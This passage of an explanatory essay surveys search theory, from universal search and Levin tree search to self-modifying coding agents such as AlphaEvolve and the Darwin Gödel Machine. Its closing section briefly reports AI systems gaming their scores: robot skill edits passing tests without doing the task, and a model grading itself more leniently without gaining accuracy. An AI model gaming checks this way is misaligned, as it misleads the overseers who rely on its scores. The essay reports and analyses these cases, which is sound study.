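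A little structure is enough to break that assumption. Igel and Toussaint show that excluding functions in which neighbouring candidates can differ by the largest possible amount is sufficient. But Wolpert points out that a non-uniform distribution doesn't by itself justify any particular algorithm, since it might favour one that always moves towards worse scores. An algorithm's performance depends on how well it matches the distribution of problems it meets, so its designer needs a reason to expect a match.

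Montañez claims that the objection does not apply to his result, because favourable problems are a small proportion of the possible ones whatever their real distribution. The proportion is small, but it does not measure how often those problems occur. If 30% of owners never change the factory setting, a search that starts there opens 30% of locks on the first try, even though that setting is one of 2^40 possible codes. Montañez accepts that an algorithm can have an expected advantage if the real distribution is biased towards problems that favour it.

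One general reason to expect a match is that real problems may tend to have short descriptions. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (2023), Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the labels of real datasets, including two standard image collections. The labels shrank far more than random ones could, even after counting the bits needed to store the network. Networks designed for images also generalised well on tables of data about airline delays and web page clicks. This is good evidence that a preference for simplicity helps in learning from examples.

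It helps much less in blind search. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, replace the uniform average with one that weights each function f in proportion to 2^(−K(f)), where K(f) is its description length given X and Y. Some algorithms then do better than others. But the expected number of tries to find the maximum still grows in proportion to the number of candidates, even for algorithms that no computer could run. The constant of proportionality may be tiny, perhaps 2^(−100), so the theorem allows large differences in practice.

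The growth comes from functions that are zero everywhere except at one candidate, as with the lock. Such a function takes only about log₂|X| bits to describe, so it keeps substantial weight even when simple functions are weighted more heavily. Its simplicity doesn't help the search, because each failed try eliminates only one candidate.

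## Universal search when solutions can be checked

Blind search on the lock eliminates one setting per try. Another approach is to search through programs that produce solutions. A short program can print a very long solution, and it can use anything in the problem statement, such as the lock's wiring diagram. Levin's 1973 search procedure runs all possible programs at once.

### Sharing time among all programs

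In Levin's universal search, as described in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002), each program of ℓ bits gets a fraction 2^(−ℓ) of the computing time. A 10-bit program therefore gets about a thousandth of the time and a 20-bit program about a millionth. The checker tests every output a program prints, and the testing time comes out of that program's share. The search stops at the first output that passes.

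These shares never exceed the available time if every program marks its own end. If we toss a coin for each bit until the bits form a complete program, the chance of getting a particular ℓ-bit program is 2^(−ℓ). No complete program is the beginning of another, so each series of tosses gives at most one program. The chances, and therefore the shares, sum to at most 1. The programs have to run side by side because many never halt, so a search that finished each program before starting the next would get stuck.

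Suppose a program of ℓ bits solves the problem in T steps, including the check. After S steps in total, this program has received S/2^ℓ of them, so it finishes when S/2^ℓ = T. The search therefore ends after at most

2^ℓ × T

steps. Another program may succeed earlier, but none can delay this one.

A computer that runs one program at a time can search in rounds. In round i, it runs each program of length ℓ ≤ i bits for 2^(i−ℓ) steps, then starts again with twice the time. Solomonoff gives a total time of less than 2 × 2^ℓ × T for this kind of schedule, which holds if the last round is exactly as long as necessary. If the last round is nearly twice as long as necessary, the total can approach 4 × 2^ℓ × T.

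With T = 1,000 steps, finding a 20-bit program takes 2^20 × 1,000 steps, or about 10^9, which an ordinary computer performs in seconds. Finding a 100-bit program, which is only as long as about twelve characters of ordinary text, takes about 1.3 × 10^33 steps. A machine that performs 10^18 steps a second, roughly the speed of the fastest supercomputers, would need about 40 million years.

The program with the smallest product of running time and 2^length, where length is in bits, need not be the shortest or the fastest. Each extra bit doubles this product, so ten extra bits are worthwhile only if they make the program more than about a thousand times faster. For the 40-switch lock, a program that contains the code needs about 40 bits for the code alone. A shorter program can count through the settings, but it may need 2^40 tries. The product is at least about 2^40 for both programs, so universal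 search is no better than blind search here. If the problem statement includes the wiring diagram, universal search may be much faster.

The factor 2^ℓ depends on the program's length ℓ but not on the size of the problem. For example, multiplication can quickly check a proposed factorization of a large number, but nobody knows the fastest way to find one. If a 1,000-bit program factors numbers faster than any known method, universal search takes at most 2^1000 times as long as that program, however large the number. Its running time therefore grows no faster than the program's, but the factor is about 10^301.

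A designer can't turn the bound into a deadline, since ℓ and T are unknown until the search succeeds. If the problem has no solution, the search never stops. However, a long search without success does rule out short, fast programs. For example, if the search has failed after 10^18 steps, we know that no 20-bit program solves the problem in less than about 10^12 steps.

Any rival search method is also a program, so universal search runs it too. Hutter illustrates this with a schedule by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi that runs program 1 every second step, program 2 every second remaining step, and so on. This schedule is at most a constant factor slower than the rounds described above, though it looks much cruder, because one of the programs on its list carries out those rounds. By the same argument, if a system starts with universal search, no single improved version of it can be more than a constant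 factor faster. But the constant may be 10^30, and in practice self-improvement is worthwhile because it can reduce that constant.

The correctness guarantee depends entirely on the checker. Suppose the sorting checker tests only for ascending order and doesn't compare the contents of the two lists. An empty list would then pass, so the search would probably stop at a program that prints one, which is shorter than any program that sorts. But the preference for short programs also makes some shortcuts unlikely. A lookup table for 100 test lists needs thousands of bits, so a sorting program of a few hundred bits would pass the tests long before the table did.

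### Replacing the check with a proof

Universal search is poorly suited to multiplying two large matrices. Hutter points out that it must check every candidate product, and the known exact checks take about as long as the fastest known multiplication. The randomised test with vectors of zeros and ones is quicker, but the search may submit billions of wrong products, so each test has to be more reliable. With fifty random vectors per product, the chance of accepting any of a billion wrong products is below one in a million. The running time includes the factor 2^ℓ with either kind of check.

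Hutter's own algorithm requires a proof about the program instead of checking each answer. The designer supplies a specification, such as a slow program that gives the right answers. A competing program p qualifies if a proof in a fixed formal system shows that p gives the specified output on every input x within t(x) steps. Nobody has to know p, t or the proof in advance.

The algorithm divides its time among three processes:

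- One process gets 10% of the time and goes through all possible proofs. When it finds a proof that some p qualifies with a time bound t, it adds the pair to a list.
- Another 10% goes to computing t(x) for the pairs on the list. Each pair gets a share that halves with every bit of p and t, as in universal search.
- The remaining 80% goes to running the program with the lowest t(x) found so far. The process runs it for 1 step, then starts again for 2, 4, 8 and so on, and switches to a better program when one becomes available. It prints the output of the first program that halts.

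For every qualifying program p, the total time on input x is at most

5 × t(x) + d × (time to compute t(x)) + c,

where d and c depend on p but not on x. The 5 comes from the schedule. The final run can be twice as long as necessary, and all the earlier runs together take about as long again, which gives a factor of 4. Since the runs get only 80% of the time, the factor becomes 4/0.8 = 5.

The huge factor of universal search now appears in the constants d and c. If the proof has L bits, c is about 40 × 2^(L+1) × L², up to a constant, so a proof of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters, gives about 10^309 steps. The constant d is 40 × 2^(length of p + length of t), which is about 4 × 10^13 if p and t have 20 bits each. Hutter admits that these constants are "tremendous". A system that solves many instances has to run the c steps only once, because the search for proofs does not depend on the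 input, but it could never finish 10^309 steps.

Manuel Blum discovered that some problems have no fastest program, only an endless sequence of longer and faster ones. Requiring proofs avoids this difficulty. Hutter argues that the requirement excludes little for well-specified problems, because people usually prove that their algorithms work. If a program has no time bound that is easy to compute, its actual running time can serve as the bound t(x), but then the factor rises from 5 to 5 + d. He says the theorem does not help at all with poorly specified problems.

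Hutter's algorithm cannot be proved correct within the formal system it uses to check other programs. A proof in that system that the algorithm always meets the specification would also show that the system is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. The algorithm's correctness therefore has to be argued from outside the system. The same limit matters for the Gödel machine, which also searches through proofs.

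### How experience shortens programs

Universal search is practical only if the programs it needs are short, and their length depends on the language we write them in. Solomonoff proposed that a system should revise its language after each solved problem. In his version, each program has a prior probability P, which determines its share of the time. The search takes about T/P steps, and P corresponds to a length of log₂(1/P) bits.

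He illustrates this with a system that learns arithmetic notation from examples such as "35, 41, +: 76". It builds programs from seven symbols, three for the parts of the input and four for the arithmetic operations. The program for this example is "first part, second part, add". If all the symbols are equally likely, its probability is 1/7 × 1/7 × 1/7 = 1/343, or 8.4 bits. After many examples, the system can assign a probability near 1 to programs that begin with the first and second parts, which raises the probability of the whole program to about 1/7, or 2.8 bits. The last symbol almost always matches the sign in the example, so using this regularity as well brings the probability close to 1. Together, the two regularities reduce the search time from about 343T to about T.

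More generally, the system looks for a shorter joint description of everything it has solved. If a sequence of operations occurs often, the system gives it a short name, which shortens every later program that uses it. Solomonoff suggests spending about as long on this compression as the original problem took. Compression is a search for the best result in limited time, so the system could eventually use the same search procedure for it. He expected human operators to do the compression at first. When he wrote, the only part of the system that had been programmed was a text compressor.

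Suppose the 100-bit program contains an 80-bit routine from earlier problems. If it is obvious which routine to use, only 20 bits remain to be found, and the search takes about 10^9 steps instead of 1.3 × 10^33. If the routine is one of about a thousand equally likely ones in a library, specifying it takes another ten bits, and the search takes about 10^12 steps, which is still easily feasible.

### How much training data can help

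Language models offer a practical way to learn such a prior. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, treat a model's chain of reasoning as a path h of T steps, to which the model assigns a probability P(h). The length of the path in bits is ℓ(h) = log₂(1/P(h)), and finding it costs about 2^ℓ(h) × T steps. Training on data D changes the probability, so the length becomes ℓ(h|D). Dividing the old cost by the new one gives

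log₂(speed-up) = ℓ(h) − ℓ(h|D).

The difference is how many bits the data saves in describing the solution under this model. For an ideal compressor, the two lengths become K(h) and K(h|D), and the difference is the algorithmic mutual information between the data and the solution. If they share 80 of the solution's 100 bits, the best possible speed-up is 2^80, or about 10^24.

The theorem follows easily from the definitions, as Achille and Soatto acknowledge, but it is a useful measure of what training can achieve. No program can compute K, so a real model may gain much less than the ideal. Training can even slow the search if it makes the right path less probable. The formula also applies to prompts, so ten bits of relevant information in a prompt make the search about a thousand times faster.

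Their next result limits the speed-up by the complexity of the data source. Suppose a process q generates the training examples and the new task independently. The examples can help with the new task only by providing information about q, and a full description of q has only K(q) bits. For an ideal compressor, therefore,

log₂(speed-up) ≤ K(q),

up to small corrections. With a 50-bit source, no amount of data can make the 100-bit program cheaper to find than a 50-bit one, which costs about 10^18 steps. A model that starts with a poor prior can gain more than this, because training also corrects its initial inefficiency.

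Achille and Soatto conclude that learning helps most when the source is complex. This is compatible with the usual view that simple sources are easier to learn, because knowing a simple source saves few bits. For human writing, the limit on these savings may be very remote. According to an empirical regularity called Hilberg's law, the information that one stretch of text shares with the next grows as a power of their length, without levelling off. Achille and Soatto show that this could happen if the world contained an endless supply of fixed facts, a few of which come up constantly and most only rarely.

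The same formula gives the amount a system has to learn to meet a time limit. To find the 100-bit program, the system needs about 80 bits of information from training if the limit is 10^9 steps, about 40 bits if it is 10^21, and none if it is 1.3 × 10^33. A system with a checker and unlimited computing can therefore solve every solvable problem without learning anything. In chess, for example, searching every continuation would find the best move without any training.

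Achille and Soatto call such systems "savants". They predict that models with ever larger time budgets may eventually retain less information about their tasks, and they recommend rewarding speed as well as correct answers. They support the prediction with a schematic curve, not with measurements. Today's computers can already find the 20-bit program without learning, but they are far too slow to find the 100-bit one that way.

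All these results assume that a checker exists, such as a proof checker or a set of tests for code. Achille and Soatto call this setting "admittedly narrow" because most real problems also involve learning what counts as success. When a system has to learn the goal from examples, extra search time doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

### Levin tree search

Many problems call for a series of moves, so trying each complete series separately is wasteful. *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues, 2018) introduced Levin tree search, which adapts universal search to such problems. The possible series of moves form a tree that branches at each choice. A policy, often a trained neural network, assigns a probability to each move, and multiplying these along a path gives the path's probability π. The search always extends the path with the lowest value of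 d/π, where d is the number of moves. Here d replaces the running time in universal search, and 1/π replaces 2^ℓ.

If some solution has d moves and probability π, the search examines at most about d/π positions before it finds a solution. To see why, let c be the lowest value of d/π among all solutions. When the search reaches a solution with this value, every path it has examined satisfies d/π ≤ c, so d ≤ cπ. Every examined position lies on a path to an end point of the examined tree, so the number of positions is at most the sum of d over these end points. Their probabilities sum to at most 1, so the sum of d is at most c.

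Suppose solving a puzzle takes 40 moves, with two options at each move. If the policy gives each option a probability of 50%, the bound is 40 × 2^40, or about 4 × 10^13 positions. If it always gives the right move a probability of 90%, the bound falls to about 2,700 positions.

Without the factor d, the search would always extend the most probable path, so it could follow an infinite path whose probability stays at one half and never try a solution with probability one quarter. Achille and Soatto raise a similar problem with language models. Sampling chains of reasoning and letting each one run to its end can take infinitely long on average, even if most chains are short and correct, because a few may never end. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026) applies Levin tree search to such reasoning, with intermediate "thoughts" as the moves, and the same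 bound on the number of examined states holds.

The bound uses only the best solution, so it can be too high when many paths succeed. For such cases, Orseau and colleagues give a sampling method whose expected time depends, apart from a logarithmic factor, on the total probability of all solutions up to a given depth. They tested both methods on 1,000 levels of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, and found them competitive with a leading planning program.

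The bound can also serve as a training target. *Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (Orseau, Hutter and Lelis, 2023) adds up d/π over the solved problems and adjusts the policy to reduce the sum. The system solves what it can, learns from the solutions and retries the remaining problems. It learned to solve random Rubik's cubes by examining a few hundred positions each, whereas earlier machine-learning methods needed hundreds of thousands. Its policy combines many simple predictors instead of using a neural network, so training is certain to approach the best policy of this form for a given set of solutions. On a sliding puzzle with 24 tiles, the neural-network version failed on most test problems, while the new version solved each one in a fraction of a second.

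### Starting again from promising positions

Levin tree search multiplies probabilities along the whole path, so the time needed to find a solution grows quickly with its length. *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Orseau, Hutter and Lelis, 2024) reduces this time by starting a new search at every position reached. A function called a rerooter gives each position a weight, which determines the share of time for the search that starts there. A good rerooter gives large weights to positions where the search has completed part of the task.

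The main example of rerooting is a binary tree with 100 levels and one solution at the bottom. Halfway down, 1,000 positions carry a clue, and the solution lies below one of them. Levin tree search cannot use the clues and needs at least 2^99 steps in the worst case. With rerooting, the search finds the clues in about 2^50 steps and then divides its time among the searches below them. The total is about 1,000 × 2^51, or 2 × 10^18 steps, almost 300 billion times fewer. In the best case, q well-placed restarts reduce a search time of T to roughly q × T^(1/q), so four restarts could reduce 10^12 steps to about 4,000.

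Orseau and colleagues also prove that, for problems with clues of this kind, no search method can improve on their bound by more than a factor of about four. Misleading clues also take up time, and if there are infinitely many, all with equal weight, the search may never reach the solution. A modified weighting prevents this and keeps the search within a logarithmic factor of the original bound.

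The 2024 paper leaves open how to obtain a rerooter. *Structure-Induced Information for Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Tuero, Buro and colleagues, 2026) tests three kinds. One divides the positions into clusters and favours small clusters that the search has barely explored, another uses a learned estimate of the distance to the goal, and a hybrid adds the weights from the other two. The table gives the average number of positions examined per test problem for the hybrid and two other methods. One of these, Weighted A*, is an older method that uses a learned distance estimate but no policy.

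| Puzzle | Levin tree search | Hybrid rerooting | Weighted A* |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoulderDash (collecting diamonds) | 195,451 (solved 10 of 100) | 93 | 481 |
| CraftWorld (crafting items) | 306,224 | 1,348 | 1,888 |
| Sokoban | 1,914 | 1,736 | 1,201 |
| Travelling salesman on a grid | 217 | 56 | 180,381 |

Rerooting helps greatly on the first two puzzles but hardly at all on Sokoban, where the other two rerooters do worse than plain Levin tree search. Tuero and colleagues suspect that the Sokoban positions form less useful clusters. They also note that methods that did not finish training did much worse on the tests. The largest differences therefore probably reflect slower learning as well as slower search.

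A combined rerooter provably stays within a constant factor of the better component on each part of the task, provided that neither component dominates the total weight. A further experiment used BoulderDash levels with more dirt, which is irrelevant to the task but greatly increases the number of possible positions. With 50% dirt, the cluster-based rerooter solved only 605 of 10,000 training problems, while the hybrid solved 9,990.

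## Trial and error with partial feedback

The checker in universal search only accepts or rejects. Many gates also return a score, such as the number of tests a program passes. A search can use this score to compare failed attempts. Suppose the 40-switch lock has a display that shows, after each try, how many switches are in the right position. At one try per second, finding the code then takes less than a minute instead of thousands of years.

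### How many tries the replies allow

Suppose each try can return r different replies. A search chooses each try on the basis of the earlier replies, and after t tries there are at most r^t possible sequences of replies. If two targets produce the same sequence, the search makes the same tries for both and cannot tell them apart. To identify any of 2^n targets, it therefore needs r^t ≥ 2^n, or

t ≥ n / log₂(r).

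The average over equally likely targets has the same lower limit, so choosing tries at random doesn't avoid it.

The display can show 41 readings, from 0 to 40. Since 40/log₂(41) is about 7.5, no method can identify every code in fewer than eight tries. Getting close to eight would require all 41 readings to be about equally likely at each try. But on the first try, about 20 switches are right whatever the searcher enters, and readings near 0 or 40 almost never occur. The first reading therefore gives about 3.7 bits on average, compared with 5.4 if all readings were equally likely. For long codes of n switches, the best known methods need about 2n/log₂(n) tries, which would be about 15 for 40 switches.

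A much simpler method starts with all switches down and then flips one switch at a time. The switch stays up if the reading rises and goes back down if the reading falls. After the starting try and 39 flips, the reading also determines the position of the last switch, so the lock opens by the 41st try. Each flip can only raise or lower the reading by one, so it gives at most one bit.

The formula gives only a lower limit on the number of tries. For the lock without a display, r is 2 and the limit is 40, but blind search needs 5.5 × 10^11 tries on average. A reply gives a whole bit only if success and failure are equally likely. A failed try on this lock excludes one code in a trillion, which gives about 10^(−12) bits.

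### How the shape of the score decides the time

The simplest evolutionary algorithm keeps one setting and, on each try, flips each of the n switches independently with probability 1/n. On average one switch changes per try, but any number can. The new setting replaces the old one if it scores at least as high. The algorithm uses the replies only for this comparison.

Suppose the score is the number of correct switches and i of them are still wrong. The chance of flipping one particular wrong switch and nothing else is

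(1/n) × (1 − 1/n)^(n−1) ≥ 1/(e·n).

With i wrong switches, an improvement therefore takes at most e·n/i tries on average. Adding up these waits from i = n down to i = 1 gives about e·n·ln n, or 400 tries for the lock, with more than 100 of them for the last switch alone. Flipping exactly one random switch per try takes only about 140 tries in total, but this search gets stuck at any setting where flipping any one switch lowers the score.

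Stefan Droste, Thomas Jansen and Ingo Wegener published a standard analysis of this algorithm in 2002. The table gives its approximate running time for five scores, each of which is highest for the correct code.

| What the score rewards | Average number of tries | For 40 switches |
|---|---|---|
| Each correct switch | e·n·ln n | 400 |
| Correct switches before the first wrong one, from left to right | 0.86·n² | 1,400 |
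| Each correct switch, except that one or two wrong switches score worse than three | e·n³ | 170,000 |
| Only the complete code | of the order of 2^n | 10^12 |
| Each wrong switch, except that the complete code scores highest | of the order of n^n | 10^64 |

In the third case, the search soon has all but three switches right and then has to flip exactly those three at once. In the last case, the score leads the search to the setting with every switch wrong, where it can improve only by flipping all 40 at once, which has a probability of 40^(−40). A misleading score is therefore far worse than no score. The algorithm still finds the code eventually with probability 1, because any setting can change into any other, but the expected wait is too long for this guarantee to be useful in practice.

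All five goals have almost the same description length, since each consists of a 40-bit code and a short scoring rule. The difference in time comes entirely from how the score changes between neighbouring settings. A designer who scores programs by the number of tests they pass assumes that higher-scoring programs are usually fewer edits away from a correct one.

It is often hard to tell in advance whether such an assumption holds. In *Exceeding Computational Complexity*, Xiong (2023) divides nine numbers into two groups with equal sums. His first attempt leaves a difference of 360, one exchange reduces it to 48, and another makes the sums equal. Exhaustive search might have to check 256 divisions. He calls a search intelligent if the computation it needs grows only in proportion to the size of the problem, but he gives no method that achieves this in general. A small difference between the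 sums doesn't mean that an equal division is only a few exchanges away.

### Chaitin's evolving programs

Gregory Chaitin, a founder of the theory of Kolmogorov complexity, developed a mathematical model of evolution, which he calls metabiology. He presented it in the 2012 book *Proving Darwin*. The organism is a single program that prints a whole number and halts, and a larger number means higher fitness. A mutation is a program that reads the current organism and prints a new one. A mutation of k bits has probability 2^(−k). The new organism replaces the old one if it prints a larger number.

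The goal is to reach the largest number that any program of up to N bits can print, known as the busy beaver number BB(N). Chaitin compares three ways of getting there and counts the mutations each one tries:

- Exhaustive search generates every organism from scratch and needs about 2^N.
- Cumulative mutation, in which each organism builds on the last, needs between N² and N³.
- Direct design, in which somebody always picks the best next mutation, needs about N.

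With N = 1,000, exhaustive search takes about 10^301 mutations, cumulative mutation between a million and a billion, and direct design about a thousand.

The proof uses Ω, the probability that a program chosen by coin tosses halts. Anyone who knows the first N bits of Ω can find BB(N) by running all programs side by side until the total probability of those that have halted reaches the value given by those bits. Any program of up to N bits that is still running will then never halt. The organism contains an estimate of Ω that is too low, and mutation number k adds 2^(−k) to it. If the new estimate is still too low, the organism prints a larger number and survives. If it is too high, the organism runs forever and selection eliminates it.

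Each verdict thus reveals at most one bit of Ω, and direct design gets all N bits by trying mutations 1 to N in order. A random process has to find the right mutation by chance each time. Specifying the number k takes slightly more than log₂(k) bits, so mutation k has a probability slightly below 1/k and takes slightly more than k tries on average. The N waiting times therefore add up to N² times a slowly growing factor. No method can succeed with far fewer than N mutations, because each verdict has only two possible values and the N bits of Ω have no shorter description.

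Selection in this model requires knowing whether the new organism will ever halt, which no program can determine in general. Chaitin therefore assumes an oracle, an imaginary device that answers this question. The times count only mutations, not the time the oracle would take to answer. BB(N) grows faster than any computable function, so no real program could reach it for every N within a computable time. Replacing the oracle with a time limit makes selection computable, but the goal then becomes the largest number that a program can print within the limit. Chaitin's proof does not cover that goal.

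### Which functions can evolve

In 2007, Leslie Valiant, who introduced PAC learning in 1984, proposed a definition of evolvability that needs no oracle. An organism responds to conditions x drawn from a fixed distribution. The ideal response f(x) is +1 or −1, and the organism's current response is r(x). Its performance is the average of f(x)·r(x), which is 1 if every response is right, 0 if half are right and −1 if none are.

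In each generation, the organism produces a limited number of mutants, and the performance of each is estimated from a sample of conditions. If some mutants outperform the organism by at least a fixed tolerance, one of them becomes the next organism. Otherwise, a mutant that performs about as well as the organism succeeds it. A class of functions is evolvable if, for every f in the class and any starting organism, this process reaches a performance of at least 1 − ε with probability at least 1 − ε. The numbers of mutants, sampled conditions and generations must all be bounded by a polynomial in 1/ε and the number of inputs, n.

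The mutation procedure receives no information about which conditions the organism got wrong. Vitaly Feldman proved in 2008 that a class of functions is evolvable if and only if it can be learned efficiently under this restriction, using only correlational statistical queries. In such a query, the learner names a function g and receives the average of g(x)·f(x), where f is the target function, to within a tolerance τ. Such a learner can simulate evolution because an organism's performance is itself an average of this kind. To prove the converse, Feldman adds a small multiple of g to the organism's behaviour, so that selection reveals whether g correlates with f.

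Valiant proved that conjunctions, which require several inputs to be "on" together, are evolvable if all combinations of inputs are equally likely. Suppose an alarm should sound exactly when switches A, B and C are all up. An alarm that always sounds is wrong in 7/8 of cases, one that checks only A is wrong in 3/8, and one that checks A and B is wrong in 1/8. Adding a correct switch always reduces the error, but adding an irrelevant switch D to A also reduces it, from 3/8 to 1/4, so the mutations must be able to swap one switch for another. Feldman later proved that no single mutation procedure works for conjunctions under every distribution of inputs.

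Parity functions are not evolvable. For a parity function, the alarm should sound when an odd number of switches in some hidden subset are up. If all combinations of switch positions are equally likely, the alarms for any two different subsets agree in exactly half of cases, so a guess that includes 19 of the 20 right switches and no others scores no better than a coin toss.

Asking about other functions helps little. For any function g, the squares of its correlations with all 2^n parities add up to at most 1. With a tolerance of 0.01, g can have a noticeable correlation with at most 10,000 parities, so a reply near zero rules out only those. A learner may need about 100 million queries with 40 switches, and about 10^26 with 100 switches.

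However, anyone who sees individual examples can easily find the hidden subset. Each example shows whether the number of raised switches in the subset is odd or even, which gives a linear equation in 40 unknowns. Fifty random examples determine the subset with probability above 99.9%, and a computer can solve the equations instantly. Averaging the examples into a score removes nearly all of this information.

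### Counterexamples in program repair

*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) measures the value of individual counterexamples in a controlled setting. Each program takes eight yes/no inputs and combines them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, using seven operators. Each operator can be AND, OR or XOR, so there are 3^7 = 2,187 possible programs. The starting program uses only AND. A hidden table gives the correct output for all 256 input combinations, and the repair procedure must find the program that matches it. The procedure is an explicit search and involves no language model.

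Lu compared two versions that go through the candidates in the same order. The blind version submits each candidate to the checker. When the checker rejects a candidate, the guided version receives the first input on which that candidate is wrong and stores it. It then skips every later candidate that fails on any stored input. Programmers call this method counterexample-guided synthesis. Lu ran both versions on all 2,187 targets in 16 different orders.

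The blind version needed 1,094 checker calls on average, matching the formula (N + 1)/2 for a single success among N = 2,187 candidates. The guided version averaged 10.42 calls and never needed more than 35. Identifying one of 2,187 programs takes about 11 bits, so each call supplied roughly one bit. A reply has 257 possible values, so it could supply up to about eight bits.

The count of calls leaves out the work of filtering. The guided version still examines the same candidates as the blind one, about 1,094 on average, and compares them with the stored inputs. Lu warns against treating the hundredfold reduction in calls as a hundredfold reduction in computing time. Fewer calls save a lot of time if each one runs a slow test suite, but much less if a call takes little longer than the filtering.

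Both versions solve the same tasks. A true counterexample never eliminates a correct candidate, so the guided version returns the same program as the blind one after fewer calls. To solve new tasks, the procedure needs permission to change other operators. It could reach 81 targets when it could change only the four operators next to the inputs, and 2,187 when it could change all seven. One target outside the 81 is a program that outputs "yes" if the first four inputs are all "yes" or the last four are. This program must output "yes" when the first four inputs are "yes" and the rest are "no". But the three operators that combine the last four inputs then produce "no" whatever they are, so a final AND also gives "no", regardless of the other operators.

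### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, replaces random mutation with a language model. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the loop. A user supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores programs. The system draws earlier programs from a database, uses language models to propose changes to them, compiles and scores the results, and adds the best correct ones to the database. To avoid filling the database with near-copies, it also maintains separate populations or keeps programs that differ in features such as length.

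DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is best known for finding a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice. On more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. DeepMind also reported a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources on average. According to DeepMind, AlphaEvolve needs thousands of model samples, whereas its predecessor FunSearch needed millions.

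In the mathematical cases, the evaluator can confirm the result exactly. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) applies an open-source version of the method to one such case, the problem of how many ones a grid of zeros and ones can contain without certain forbidden patterns. Any valid grid, however the search found it, proves that the maximum is at least the number of ones in that grid. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) notes that the method works only in fields that have evaluators.

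Writing the evaluator can take more effort than running the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting the scoring to steer the system towards valid solutions. They understood many details of what they wanted only when they saw the first results. A goal that seems to fit in a few lines can therefore need a much longer description before a search can safely optimise for it.

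### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine applies the same kind of search to a coding agent's code. The agent's tools, prompts and workflow can change, but the underlying language model stays fixed. A second model reads the log of a failed task and proposes a general improvement, which the agent implements in its own code.

To choose a parent from the archive, Zhang and colleagues give each agent with score s and c working children a weight of

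1/(1 + e^(−10(s − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + c).

If neither has children, an agent that scores 50% is about ten times as likely to become a parent as one that scores 20%. Once the higher-scoring agent has nine children and the other still has none, they are about equally likely to become parents. To save money, each new agent first attempts ten tasks, and only promising agents attempt larger sets of up to 200. One run on SWE-bench still takes about two weeks and, in the paper's words, "incurs significant API costs".

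The search added tools for viewing and replacing parts of files, whereas the original agent had to rewrite whole files. It also added repeated attempts at a task, with a model selecting the best one. Zhang and colleagues compared the full system, which reached 50.0% on SWE-bench, with three reduced versions. One always modified the highest-scoring agent and reached 39.7%. Another kept the original agent as the editor of all later versions and reached 39.0%. The third had no archive, always modified the latest working version, and reached 23.0%. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored below their own parents, so the archive probably helped the search get past temporary declines.

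Some of the gains carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the search had not used, the best agent scored 59.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 19.0% for the original agent. On Polyglot, the gains with two other models were only about one percentage point. It takes statistics to tell whether a higher benchmark score shows a real gain.

It is also unclear how much the failure logs guide the changes. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) tests this using the fact that the system usually picks at random which failure to show. If the log directs the edit, the new agent should solve the logged task more often than other tasks its parent failed. Across 145 edits, new agents solved the logged task in 8.3% of cases and the others in 11.6%. The test would have had an 89% chance of detecting an advantage of eight percentage points. A typical edit on SWE-bench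 repaired about seven tasks and broke about six.

In He's simulation, edits had no effect on average, but some helped and others hurt. With the original selection rules, the best simulated score had a median of 51%, close to the observed 50%. The system may therefore work much like random mutation with selection. The simulation takes its parameters from the observed runs, so it shows only that this explanation could account for the result. The test would also fail to detect an edit that helps equally on all tasks.

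Feedback can direct edits in other settings. When a small language model, Qwen3-4B, revised its own instructions, showing it a particular failure made it 20 percentage points more likely to repair that failure than showing it a similar one. For another small model, the difference was seven points and not statistically significant. Even successful repairs can do harm elsewhere. In an earlier experiment, Qwen3-4B revised instructions that contained no deliberate errors, and its revisions lowered the overall score by 19 points on average, often because they changed the line that controlled the length and format of answers.

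### Successors at equal cost

Later systems mainly change how the search allocates its trials or what it may edit. The Huxley–Gödel Machine chooses which agents to modify by the success of their descendants, because an agent that scores well may still be a poor starting point. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes how Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while it works on a task. Hyperagents can also edit the procedure that produces modifications, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026).

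*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) cites scores of 56.7% for the Huxley–Gödel Machine and 78.3% for the Mendel Gödel Machine on a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks. The systems used different language models, so the difference does not show which search method is better.

In the paper's own experiment, all methods use the same language model and the same number of checker evaluations, 9,280 per run on Polyglot. The new method first tests 96 edits to fit a simple formula that predicts an edit's value from its text and its parent's score. At each later step, it runs only the most promising of eight proposals. The table gives scores on tasks the search had not used, averaged over twelve runs.

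| Model | Starting agent | Huxley–Gödel selection | Predicting before running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.4% | 64.0% | 65.2% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 25.7% | 28.4% |

Individual runs typically score three or four points above or below these averages, so prediction's advantage is small relative to the variation between runs. Prediction uses more than four fifths of its evaluations to fit the formula.

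### Gamed scores

A search can also raise the score without getting closer to the goal. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes a robotics study in which changes to a robot's skills repeatedly passed their tests, yet the robot never completed the target task. In another study, a model judged its own answers and accepted more and more of them, while its accuracy on hidden questions stayed the same.

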